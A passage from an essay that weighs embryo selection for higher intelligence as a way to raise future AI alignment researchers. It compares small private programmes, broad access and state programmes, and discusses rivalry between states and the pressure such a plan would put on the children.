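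Hank Greely, who directs Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, told the Wall Street Journal that many people worry about the rich creating a "genetically super caste". Neither a gain of six IQ points nor the programme of 1,000 children shifted by 3 SDs would create one. Roughly 130 million children are born worldwide each year. If a single bell curve described them all, about 4,100 would be more than 4 SDs above the mean without enhancement, and the programme would add 159.

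A programme might instead produce a group of 1,000 people averaging 6 SDs above the mean. Ability at that level occurs naturally in about one person in a billion, so perhaps eight people alive have it, and the programme would add the 500 or so in the upper half of the group. They would know one another and might all make the same mistakes. In an online argument about gene editing, one critic said that people mostly behave well because they have little power and have to answer to others, and expected enhanced people to have much more power and less accountability. Benson-Tilsen replied that even a brilliant person acting alone can't do what a self-improving AI could, but he accepts that a large organisation of such people might be dangerous.

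The stronger the technology, then, the more it matters that it spreads quickly. The worried families' head start depends on its spreading slowly.

### Competition between states

Governments could enhance more children than any private group. At the rate Willy and Faria cite, China carried out about a million IVF cycles in 2018. They argue that if reproductive technology proves safe and effective, countries that adopt it will probably gain an advantage over those that don't. In 2024, President Emmanuel Macron promised a "demographic rearmament" of France, including better access to fertility treatment, and China's government called for medical insurance to cover such treatment.

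These programmes aim to increase births, and Israel's also aims to reduce genetic diseases. Willy and Faria describe no state that selects for intelligence, and Singapore's voters objected to a far milder scheme. But once a government pays for IVF and embryo testing, adding an IQ score would cost little. An American study that Willy and Faria cite estimated that public spending on IVF returns about seven times as much over the child's life.

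A state that enhanced children for national power would have little reason to care about alignment. Willy and Faria point out that a country's ability to develop AI depends on having enough able researchers. A government that raised such people to keep up with its rivals would probably want them to build AI. Its programme could easily have the worst ratio of capabilities work to alignment work of any considered here.

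In another online discussion, Benson-Tilsen argued that a dictator who wanted an obedience score would need geneticists and psychologists willing to build one for that country's population, and would have to repeat the work for every other trait. The other participant answered that spies could steal the skills, so any country's lead would last only months, and expected an arms race to produce the most intelligent and politically loyal embryos possible. Benson-Tilsen wished for more historical evidence on how states behave in such cases. He also said he values the public's horror of eugenics partly because it discourages states from controlling reproduction.

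The need for specialists is a real obstacle, but a state could overcome the shortage of data that makes a study of alignment researchers unworkable. Conformity is a common trait, and a government that holds the DNA, school reports and military tests of millions of citizens could study it on a larger scale than any group of parents could.

An enhancement race between governments would at least be slow, because the children would need 20 years to grow up. A six-month lead would matter little, and governments would have time to negotiate. The more immediate danger is that a government left behind would rush its AI research. Sharing the enhancement technology would make that less likely.

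### A child who never hears of alignment

The strategies also differ in how much they depend on any one child. In the model, the large programme produces one alignment researcher for every 740,000 births, and the small programme produces one for every 126. Nobody in the large programme could tell a particular child that the plan depended on her. The organisers of the small programme could know every child by name, and they would lose an eighth of their result if one of the eight expected researchers went into medicine instead. The small programme works only if its children choose alignment unusually often, which gives the adults around them a constant reason to push them towards it. Children in a state programme might face less pressure from their parents but more from schools and the army.

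If no child in any of these programmes ever heard of alignment, the worried families' strategy would fail completely. They would have paid up to $50,000 each for children who may be healthy and clever but would not work on the problem. A state would still get the workers and engineers it wanted, and some of them would build AI. Under broad access, parents would still get children with a lower risk of some diseases and perhaps a few more IQ points, and society would get doctors and scientists who are somewhat more able.

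Only broad access gives ordinary families a good reason to take part whatever their children end up doing. That reason justifies broad access as medicine and as a choice for parents, but not yet as protection against AI. If none of the children went into alignment and even a few went into capabilities research, their direct effect on AI safety would be negative, and those who became doctors and diplomats would have to make up for it. They would have a much better chance of doing so if governments had restricted AI development before the children grew up.
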